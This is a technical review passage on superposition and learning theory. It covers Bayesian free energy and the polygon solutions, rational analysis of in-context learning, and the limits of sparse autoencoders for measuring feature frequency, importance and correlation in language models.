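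For six features, three of the critical points matter most:

| Solution | Sixth feature | Loss | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Output is always 0 | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Pentagon with a positive bias | Output is always its average, 1/12 | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | Stored like the others | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

The *local learning coefficient* measures how quickly the volume of nearby parameters with loss within ε of the solution's own loss shrinks as ε decreases. Apart from logarithmic factors, this volume scales as ε raised to the power of the coefficient, so a higher coefficient means a smaller volume when ε is small. For these three solutions, the coefficient is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. The network has 18 parameters, made up of 12 weights and 6 biases. Rotating the whole arrangement leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss rises in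 17 directions around the hexagon, giving a coefficient of 8.5. In the plain pentagon, a negative bias holds the sixth feature's output at zero, so small changes to that bias or to the feature's two weights also leave the loss unchanged. Excluding these three directions as well as the rotation leaves 14, giving a coefficient of 7.

The coefficient matters to a *Bayesian* learner, which keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights instead of a single setting. After n training examples, the probability of each setting is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL), where L is its average loss on those examples. The *free energy* of a region is minus the logarithm of its total weight under this rule, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, shows that for large n the free energy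 is approximately

nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, not features, and λ is the learning coefficient, not a penalty. The second term arises because the data rule out weights whose loss exceeds the solution's by much more than 1/n, leaving a fraction of the volume of order n^(−λ). *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) also interprets the same quantity as the expected training loss under the final distribution plus that distribution's distance from the prior.

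With few examples the λ term favours the pentagon, and with many the loss term favours the hexagon. They tie when

0.02055n = 1.5 log n

which gives n ≈ 445. This ignores terms that do not grow with n. The hexagon has longer columns and larger biases, so the bell-shaped prior that Chen and colleagues used makes it less probable from the start. Including this moves the tie to n ≈ 601. When they drew samples from the actual distribution, the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples.

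The agreement is good, though using the two main terms alone would have put the change at least about a quarter too early. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the constant terms are poorly understood, and they assumed that most of the difference comes from the prior. Below about 400 examples, many samples lay far from any known critical point, so we can learn little from the formula there.

The theory also offers a way to choose between solutions with the same loss. According to *Patterning* (2026), the learning coefficient determines which of them the Bayesian distribution favours.

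### Staircases in training

Ordinary training follows one setting of the weights downhill, so none of this has to apply to it. Chen and colleagues tested whether it does by training networks on 1,000 examples. They started from a noisy square because that makes a run likely to pass through several critical points. In fewer than ten of 30 runs, the loss stayed on a plateau, dropped abruptly and settled on another plateau. The plateau levels matched critical points on their list, and the estimated learning coefficient jumped up at each drop.

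On this basis they proposed the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, whenever training moves from one critical point to another, there is also some sample size at which a Bayesian learner's preference changes from the first to the second. Most of the transitions they observed supported the hypothesis, but two were inconclusive.

The staircases are weaker evidence than they look, because almost any downhill path would produce a rising staircase of complexity, even if complexity had no influence on the path. Gradient descent lowers the loss regardless of how complex the solutions are, and the critical points on this list with a lower loss generally have a higher coefficient. Neubauer and Assis found the same association at other sparsities.

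The individual transitions also fit the Bayesian account poorly. The only transition that both the free energy formula and the sampling support is from the pentagon to the hexagon, and Chen and colleagues never saw it in training. Some runs instead moved from the plain pentagon to the pentagon with a positive bias. The formula never makes this second pentagon the most probable solution, because the hexagon has the same coefficient and a lower loss. The second pentagon becomes more probable than the plain one only at about 1,600 examples, and these runs used 1,000. The move is still consistent with the hypothesis, which requires only that the second pentagon become more probable than the plain one at some sample size.

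Chen and colleagues note that the two kinds of transition need not coincide. A Bayesian learner can shift its preference directly to distant weights, whereas gradient descent has to move through the weights in between. Their sampling program had a similar difficulty at 4,000 examples. Most of its chains stayed near the pentagon with a positive bias, and only one moved from there to the hexagon.

The mathematics of the Bayesian case is solid, but its link to ordinary training remains a conjecture. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only conjecturally related to gradient descent. Whether the same geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects is a central open question, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026). Some theory covers an intermediate case, gradient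 descent with added random noise. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) reports that the noise pulls the weights towards regions where the set of perfect solutions has more dimensions. This may help explain which perfect solution training settles on, but a run stuck at the pentagon has not reached a perfect solution.

### The best choice after limited training

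The same kind of trade-off can be used to predict a network's behaviour without reference to its weights. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses *rational analysis*, an approach from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to a task under stated limits.

They trained small transformers on mixtures of D tasks. In one setting, each sequence is a series of balls drawn from one of D urns, and the network has to predict the next ball. A *memorising* predictor works out which of the D training urns the balls probably came from. A *generalising* predictor counts the balls of each colour, adds one to every count and predicts in proportion to the results. This method also works for new urns. The other two settings, linear regression and classification, have similar pairs of predictors.

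The memorising predictor is the best possible one for the training urns, so an explanation based only on minimal loss would always predict memorising. The transformers did memorise when there were few tasks. But with a moderate number they generalised first and memorised later, and with many they kept generalising for most or all of training.

Wurgaft and colleagues treat the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

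γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

where N is the number of training steps and ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in loss. ΔK is the difference in complexity. To estimate it, they compressed the code and stored data of each predictor, raised the two file sizes to a power β and subtracted. A memorising predictor needs a table of all D urns, so its complexity grows with D. Early in training the complexity term dominates and favours generalising. The loss term grows with N and eventually overtakes it, as nL overtakes λ log n in the free energy.

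The formula has three free parameters, α, β and γ. For each version of a setting, the researchers fitted them to 80 per cent of the combinations of N and D and held out the rest. Across 72 versions, with 11 training runs each, the predictions explained 97 per cent of the variance in the transformers' outputs for regression and agreed with 92 per cent of the outputs for classification. For the urns, the rank correlation was 0.97.

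This is an impressive fit for three parameters, since many of the versions had more than 900 combinations of N and D. But the held-out combinations came from the same grid as the others, so they test the formula mostly under conditions like those it was fitted to. A harder test was to predict how the time at which generalising gives way to memorising changes as the number of tasks grows. The formula implies that this time grows faster than D, and it did. But in the two longest experiments, of 2 million and 10 million steps, the switch to memorising came later than predicted.

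With a constant learning rate, some transformers also levelled off before they had fully switched to memorising, contrary to the formula. Lowering the learning rate during training brought them closer to the prediction, but in the regression setting this worked with 500 warm-up steps but not with 5,000. The formula does not apply at the very start of training either, when the network resembles neither predictor.

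Unlike the phase diagrams, even a perfect fit would explain only which strategy a transformer's outputs follow, not how its weights implement it.

### Could a corrected objective fit anything?

All these repairs are open to the objection that every network is optimal for some objective, since any trained weights w₀, however bad, minimize |w − w₀|². If researchers may change the objective whenever a prediction fails, no result can count against their explanation. Critics made the same complaint about adaptive stories in biology.

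The objection does not apply to weight decay when λ and the update rule come from the training program, because the analyst has nothing to choose. A claim about near-optimal networks also avoids the objection if the margin comes from comparing structures and the loss comes from the training run. The objection would apply if the analyst looked at the final structure first and then picked a margin that includes it.

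The model determines the losses and learning coefficients in the polygons' free energy, so only the constant terms leave some freedom. But nobody has shown that gradient descent minimises this free energy.

The formula for in-context strategies is only partly fixed. Compression provides a general way to calculate the complexities, and the same three fitted numbers have to work across hundreds of conditions. In three versions of the classification setting, though, the predictions were poor until the researchers multiplied the generalising predictor's code size by five. Their reason was that file size does not capture how hard it is for a transformer to copy a label from the context. But they chose the factor after seeing the misfit, so the good results in those three versions only weakly support the theory.

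A fitted objective can still be tested if it has fewer free parameters than results to predict. Suppose nobody recorded the weight decay, and a feature with I = 1 ends up with a squared weight of 0.95. The formula then gives λ = 0.1, so a feature with I = 0.1 should have a squared weight of 0.5, and one with I = 0.04 should have a weight of zero. If the network stores that last feature at nearly full strength, weight decay is the wrong explanation.

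## Measuring feature sparsity and importance in language models

The phase diagrams depend on how often each feature is active, how much its errors matter, and whether features occur independently. Researchers choose all three in a toy model, but in a language model they have to find the features first and then estimate these properties.

### How often features are active

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder. Researchers record the activity of one layer on many tokens, then train a wide network to reconstruct it from a few active units, called *latents*. Each latent has its own direction in the layer, and the set of directions is called a *dictionary*. The reconstruction is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's value. A penalty on the values, or a rule that keeps only the largest few, makes most latents zero on most tokens. If each latent matches one feature, the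 fraction of tokens on which it fires gives that feature's activation probability p.

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, counted how often latents fired in an early layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google language model, using dictionaries of about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents. In the middle of the range, firing frequency fell roughly as a power of a latent's rank, with exponents between 1.00 and 1.20. The rarest latents fired less often than the power law predicts.

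These counts are better evidence about the shape of the frequency distribution than about its level. In all three dictionaries the researchers let one latent in 256 be active on each token, so the average frequency had to be about 0.4 per cent regardless of what the model was doing. The power law also cannot hold for the most frequent latents, because with an exponent of 1 and 65,536 latents, the top 21 would need firing probabilities above 1.

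An error in the level of p hardly changes the two-feature phase diagram's prediction. At p = 1/256, the condition for storing an antipodal pair, p < 4I/(2 + 5I), holds for any importance I above 0.002. If the true p were ten times higher, it would still hold for any I above about 0.02. So if the firing rates are roughly right, typical features fall well inside the antipodal region. Observing superposition in a language model is therefore a weak test of the diagram, because almost any plausible values of p and I lead to the same prediction.

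The rare end of the distribution matters more, because it determines which features a network should drop, but the estimates are worst there. In 2023, Anthropic trained dictionaries on a one-layer transformer and saw *feature splitting*, in which several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller one. A year later, it trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. If a latent splits into eleven equal parts, each part has an eleventh of the original frequency, so p depends on the size of the dictionary.

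Concepts that text mentions more often were more likely to have a latent. Frequently mentioned chemical elements nearly always had one, while rarely mentioned elements usually did not. Even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. Because the dictionaries were fitted to text much like the model's own training data, the missing latents could mean that the model represents rare concepts differently, or just that the autoencoder was trained on too few examples of them.

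Part of this pattern follows from an optimality argument about the autoencoder. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers features that vary in several directions, so that extra latents keep improving their reconstruction. Suppose that feature i has frequency pᵢ proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and that n latents reduce its error to n^(−β). At the optimum, an extra latent would reduce the loss equally for every feature, so feature i gets a number of latents proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)). When β is smaller than α, a growing dictionary uses many of its new latents on features it has already found, and the number of discovered features grows only as the dictionary size to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α). With α = 0.2, which matches the steepest measured exponent, and β = 0.1, doubling the dictionary finds about 1.9 times as many features. If these assumptions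 hold, the number of discovered features lags only mildly behind dictionary size at realistic frequencies.

In repeated runs on synthetic data in *Position* (2025), large dictionaries also recovered frequent features more consistently across runs than rare ones. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that assigns power-law feature frequencies by default, likewise describes very rare features as difficult to learn.

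### The best sparse autoencoder can be wrong

A sparse autoencoder is itself a trained network, so one can ask which latents minimise its loss. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) answered this in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* for a simple version with shared weights, no bias and no penalty on the latents. If the model being analysed stores its features as antipodal pairs or polygons, each latent in their solution points along one true feature.

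The latents' values can still be wrong. In one example from Cui and colleagues, three features have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own dimension and the other two form an antipodal pair, so the layer holds 0.5 and 0.2. The latents come out as 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature is recovered at a fifth of its value and the third is missed, although the layer is reconstructed perfectly. They prove full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where features never occur together. The error in firing frequencies alone is small when features are rare and independent. Each member of a pair is missed on about p²/2 of inputs, which at p = 0.01 is one in 200 of its appearances.

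They also state that the solution is unique in this limit, but for a plain ReLU this can't be right, because their loss has no term that favors few active latents. For example, if four features are stored in two dimensions as antipodal pairs along the two axes, four latents along the diagonals reconstruct every point in the plane just as well as four along the axes. Each diagonal latent fires for two different features, so it has a frequency of about 2p and the wrong meaning. Adding a penalty on the sum of the latents' values breaks the tie, since for a single feature of value 1 the penalty is proportional to 1 with the correct latents and 1.41 with the diagonal ones.

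The results therefore depend on the sparsity setting, which can be set wrongly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied L0, the average number of latents active at once. They built synthetic data from 50 correlated features at right angles to each other, with 11 active on average. A trained autoencoder limited to 5 active latents reached a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct directions under the same limit. It did better by mixing correlated features into each latent, so that one active latent could stand in for several features. They prove that when L0 is too low, the correct directions are not even a local minimum of the loss.

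Training therefore moves the latents away from the true features even if they start there. Setting L0 too high also causes mixing, though many latents stay correct. To find a good L0 without knowing the features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how much the latents' directions overlap. In the synthetic data, this overlap was lowest at the true L0. For Gemma-2-2b and a small Llama model, the method gave an L0 of around 200, where the latents were also most useful for classifying text. For one Gemma layer, the overlap was nearly constant over a wide range of L0, so the method is better at ruling out bad values than at finding the exact one. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100. Because the firing frequencies add up to L0, a dictionary trained with L0 = 50 will have a quarter of the average frequency of a dictionary of the same size trained with L0 = 200.

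It is less clear whether autoencoders reach their own optimum. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) trained 200 autoencoders on synthetic data with 256 features in 64 dimensions. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered all the features, and their latents were active 10 to 28 times as often as the true features. Doubling the training time at one setting changed almost nothing.

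Plascencia suggests that trained autoencoders may not reach the theoretical minima, which would merge two features that always nest into one latent. But in that theory the latent values can be chosen freely for each input, whereas an autoencoder has to compute them in a single step. With about eight active features of size 1 to 2, the interference on an inactive feature here has a standard deviation of about 0.5, which is too much for one ReLU layer to remove cleanly. These runs may have found a solution close to the best such a network can reach.

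### How much a feature matters

Importance is harder to measure than frequency. An obvious method is to remove a feature and measure how much the model's loss rises, but this increase depends on both importance and frequency. In the toy autoencoder, removing a perfectly stored feature raises the loss by I times the feature's mean square, which is Ip/3 if the feature is active with probability p and its active values are uniform between 0 and 1. Removing a feature with I = 1 that is active 10 per cent of the time therefore raises the loss by the same amount as removing one with I = 10 that is active 1 per cent of the time, although the phase diagrams put sparsity and importance on separate axes.

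Dividing by the mean square would fix this in the toy model, but a language model's loss is not a sum of squared errors in its features, so doubling a feature's error may not quadruple its effect on the loss. Removing two features together can also increase the loss by far more than the two separate increases combined, for instance if either feature can substitute for the other.

Gradient attribution takes less compute. It multiplies a feature's value by the slope of the loss with respect to that value, but this can badly underestimate the feature's importance. In the toy model, the slope with respect to output i is −2I(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which is zero for a perfectly reconstructed feature, however important it is. In a language model, the slope on any one token is rarely zero, because the next token is uncertain. But if some weight in the model scales the feature's effect, the positive and negative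 attributions cancel on average once training has reached a minimum.

The quantity that corresponds to I is a curvature, the rate at which the loss grows with the square of a small error. One could estimate it by adding small errors along a feature's direction, but those errors also disturb every feature with an overlapping direction. The estimate therefore includes interference, which is part of what the theory is supposed to predict.

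Peter and Søgaard ranked latents by their mean squared activation, which also fell roughly as a power of rank, with exponents between 1.03 and 1.27. Keeping only the top latents in this ranking reconstructed the layer better than keeping the most frequently active ones. Mean squared activation measures how much a latent contributes to the layer's activity. It weights all directions equally, so a strong latent that later layers don't use would still rank high.

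### Features that occur together

The toy calculations also assume that features are independent, and an error in this assumption can matter more than an error in p. The loss of an antipodal pair of equally important features is q/3, where q is the probability that both are active at once, so the loss is zero if they never occur together. If the features are independent and each is active 1 per cent of the time, q is 0.0001. If each is instead active half of the time that the other is, q is 0.005 and the loss is 50 times as high, about half the loss from dropping one of the features.

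This fits what Elhage and colleagues saw in small networks. Anticorrelated features tended to share dimensions. Correlated features tended to be perpendicular, or to point in similar directions when there were too few dimensions for that.

Counting how often two sparse autoencoder latents fire together can give a wrong estimate of how correlated a language model's features are, because an autoencoder with too low an L0 mixes correlated features. Prieto and colleagues avoid this problem in their Wikipedia experiments by using words as features. Their toy autoencoder compresses a list of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage.

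With 200 hidden dimensions, the words' directions clustered by meaning, with groups such as sports terms or proper names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it favours projecting the data onto its m main directions, which places correlated words near each other. This projection requires a total squared weight of only m, while storing n features with columns of length 1 requires n, which is 50 times as much for 10,000 words and 200 dimensions.

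The months of the year formed a circle, because each month tends to appear in the same passages as its neighbours. A smaller experiment, with 12 artificial features correlated in a ring, shows when the familiar polytopes replace such a circle. The ReLU network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. From six to ten dimensions it used antipodal pairs, which take one dimension each, so 12 features need six. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own dimension.

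The network can use both mechanisms for the same word. It could barely reconstruct "Beatles" from that word alone, but did much better when related words were present. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU with its negative bias suppressed false positives. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words that passed the researchers' test, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU.

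A circle in a language model may have a cause other than correlations in the data. Networks that learn modular addition also place numbers on circles, even when the numbers are uncorrelated in the data, because the computation uses their sines and cosines. Prieto and colleagues have no complete theory of which arrangement is best for a given set of correlations, so researchers cannot yet compare a network trained on realistic data with a known optimum.

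### Neurons that match across models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) applied an optimal-allocation model to large networks in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They looked for *Rosetta neurons*, pairs of neurons in two separately trained models that are each other's closest match in activity on the same inputs. They compared language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and vision models with up to 5 billion. The number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7. Untrained networks had very few matches and no such trend.

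To explain the exponent, they assume that features have importances wᵣ proportional to r^(−β), where r is a feature's rank. Each feature has an isolation score sᵣ, the strength of its signal relative to everything else in the neuron that represents it best. The network chooses the scores to maximise

Σᵣ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ)

while their sum stays within a budget proportional to the number of neurons m. Setting the marginal returns equal gives

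sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for the rest. For large m, the cutoff grows as m^(1/β), and so does the number of features isolated well enough to match across models.

The power law for the matches was fitted to the data. Nobody measured β, and working backwards from the observed exponents gives values between about 1.4 and 2. If someone measured feature importances and found a β outside that range, the model would be wrong.

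The model predicts that, with scale, Rosetta neurons become cleaner and the others become more mixed. To test this in language models, Dravid and colleagues checked whether a neuron's output concentrates on a few tokens. In vision models, they asked GPT-5.4 whether the images that activate a neuron most share a single visual feature. Both measures moved in the predicted directions.

A stricter test would compare two growth rates. If the number of Rosetta neurons grows as m^a, the model implies that their average isolation grows as m^(1−a), with no free parameter left. The study uses two proxies for isolation, which can only confirm the direction of the change. A simulation reproduced both exponents, but it had the optimal scores built in, so it tested the matching method rather than the theory.

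The assumptions also have the awkward consequence that at β = 5/3 (an exponent of 0.6), the top feature takes almost half of the isolation budget. The budget comes from a limit on the total variance of the neurons' activity, so a single neuron would have to carry nearly half of the variance allowed. The model follows the logic of a loss-optimal explanation but derives nothing from the training loss. It maximises an estimate of how well one can read features from single neurons, and no training program computes that estimate.

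### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measure superposition with a single number per layer. They compute each latent's share aᵢ of the total activation in a sparse autoencoder and take the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−Σᵢ aᵢ log aᵢ)

If k latents have equal shares, F is k. Superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. In a test on 100 toy autoencoders with 20 features and 5 neurons, the measure's values from sparse autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with its values from the true weights.

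F is better understood as a measure of how evenly activity spreads over the latents than as the smallest number of neurons that could hold the features without interference. Bereska and colleagues give it the second interpretation, which does not follow for independent features. Suppose one feature accounts for 90 per cent of the activation and 99 others share the rest equally. F is then about 2.2, although storing all 100 without interference takes 100 dimensions. F also depends on the autoencoder's settings, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only to compare networks measured in the same way. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, they report 21,000 active latents but 5,600 effective features, and elsewhere in the paper they give about 10,000 for the same layer.

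The measure made it possible to test an earlier proposal by Elhage and colleagues that superposition makes networks vulnerable to small, deliberately misleading changes in their input. If so, *adversarial training*, which trains a network on such inputs, should reduce superposition. In image classifiers, it sometimes increased superposition instead. The number of effective features rose to as much as twice its original value with two classes, but fell by up to 60 per cent with ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. The prediction therefore does not hold in general. The explanation that replaces it, that networks add features when they have spare capacity, comes from the same experiments and still needs to be tested on new ones.

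Bereska and colleagues compressed small transformers that reverse or sort sequences, expecting to produce various degrees of superposition. Instead, performance broke down once there were fewer dimensions than effective features. They attribute this to a lack of sparsity, since these tasks use most of their features on every input. The result fits the toy theory's phase diagrams, but nobody predicted it beforehand or measured the sparsity.

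### The missing test

A direct test would be to predict the capacity of individual features from measured inputs. Researchers would pick a layer and estimate each feature's frequency, typical values, co-occurrence with other features, and importance. They would then predict every feature's capacity by numerically minimising the toy loss for those inputs and the layer's width. To get the measured capacities, they would compute them from the features' actual directions in the layer. They should not fit any parameters to the measured capacities, and the predictions should be more accurate than those from random directions or a simple rule based on frequency alone.

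The measured quantity has to be the same as the predicted one. Shi and colleagues count seven different quantities called capacity, and neither an isolation score nor an effective-feature count can replace the fraction of a dimension dedicated to a feature.

The main obstacle is that a feature's capacity depends on its overlaps with all other features, including undiscovered ones. With ten random directions per dimension, each feature has a capacity of about 0.09, but someone who had found only half the features would measure about 0.17. An incomplete dictionary therefore makes features look better separated than they are, and the missing features are mostly rare.

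A small language model trained for the purpose would be an easier place to start. Researchers could add invented words to its training text at known frequencies, so they would know some of the features in advance. They could then train several copies of the model, varying only how often one of these words appears. The theory predicts how much that word's capacity should change from copy to copy. Many of the unknown features would be the same in every copy, so they should affect the comparison much less than they affect any single measurement.
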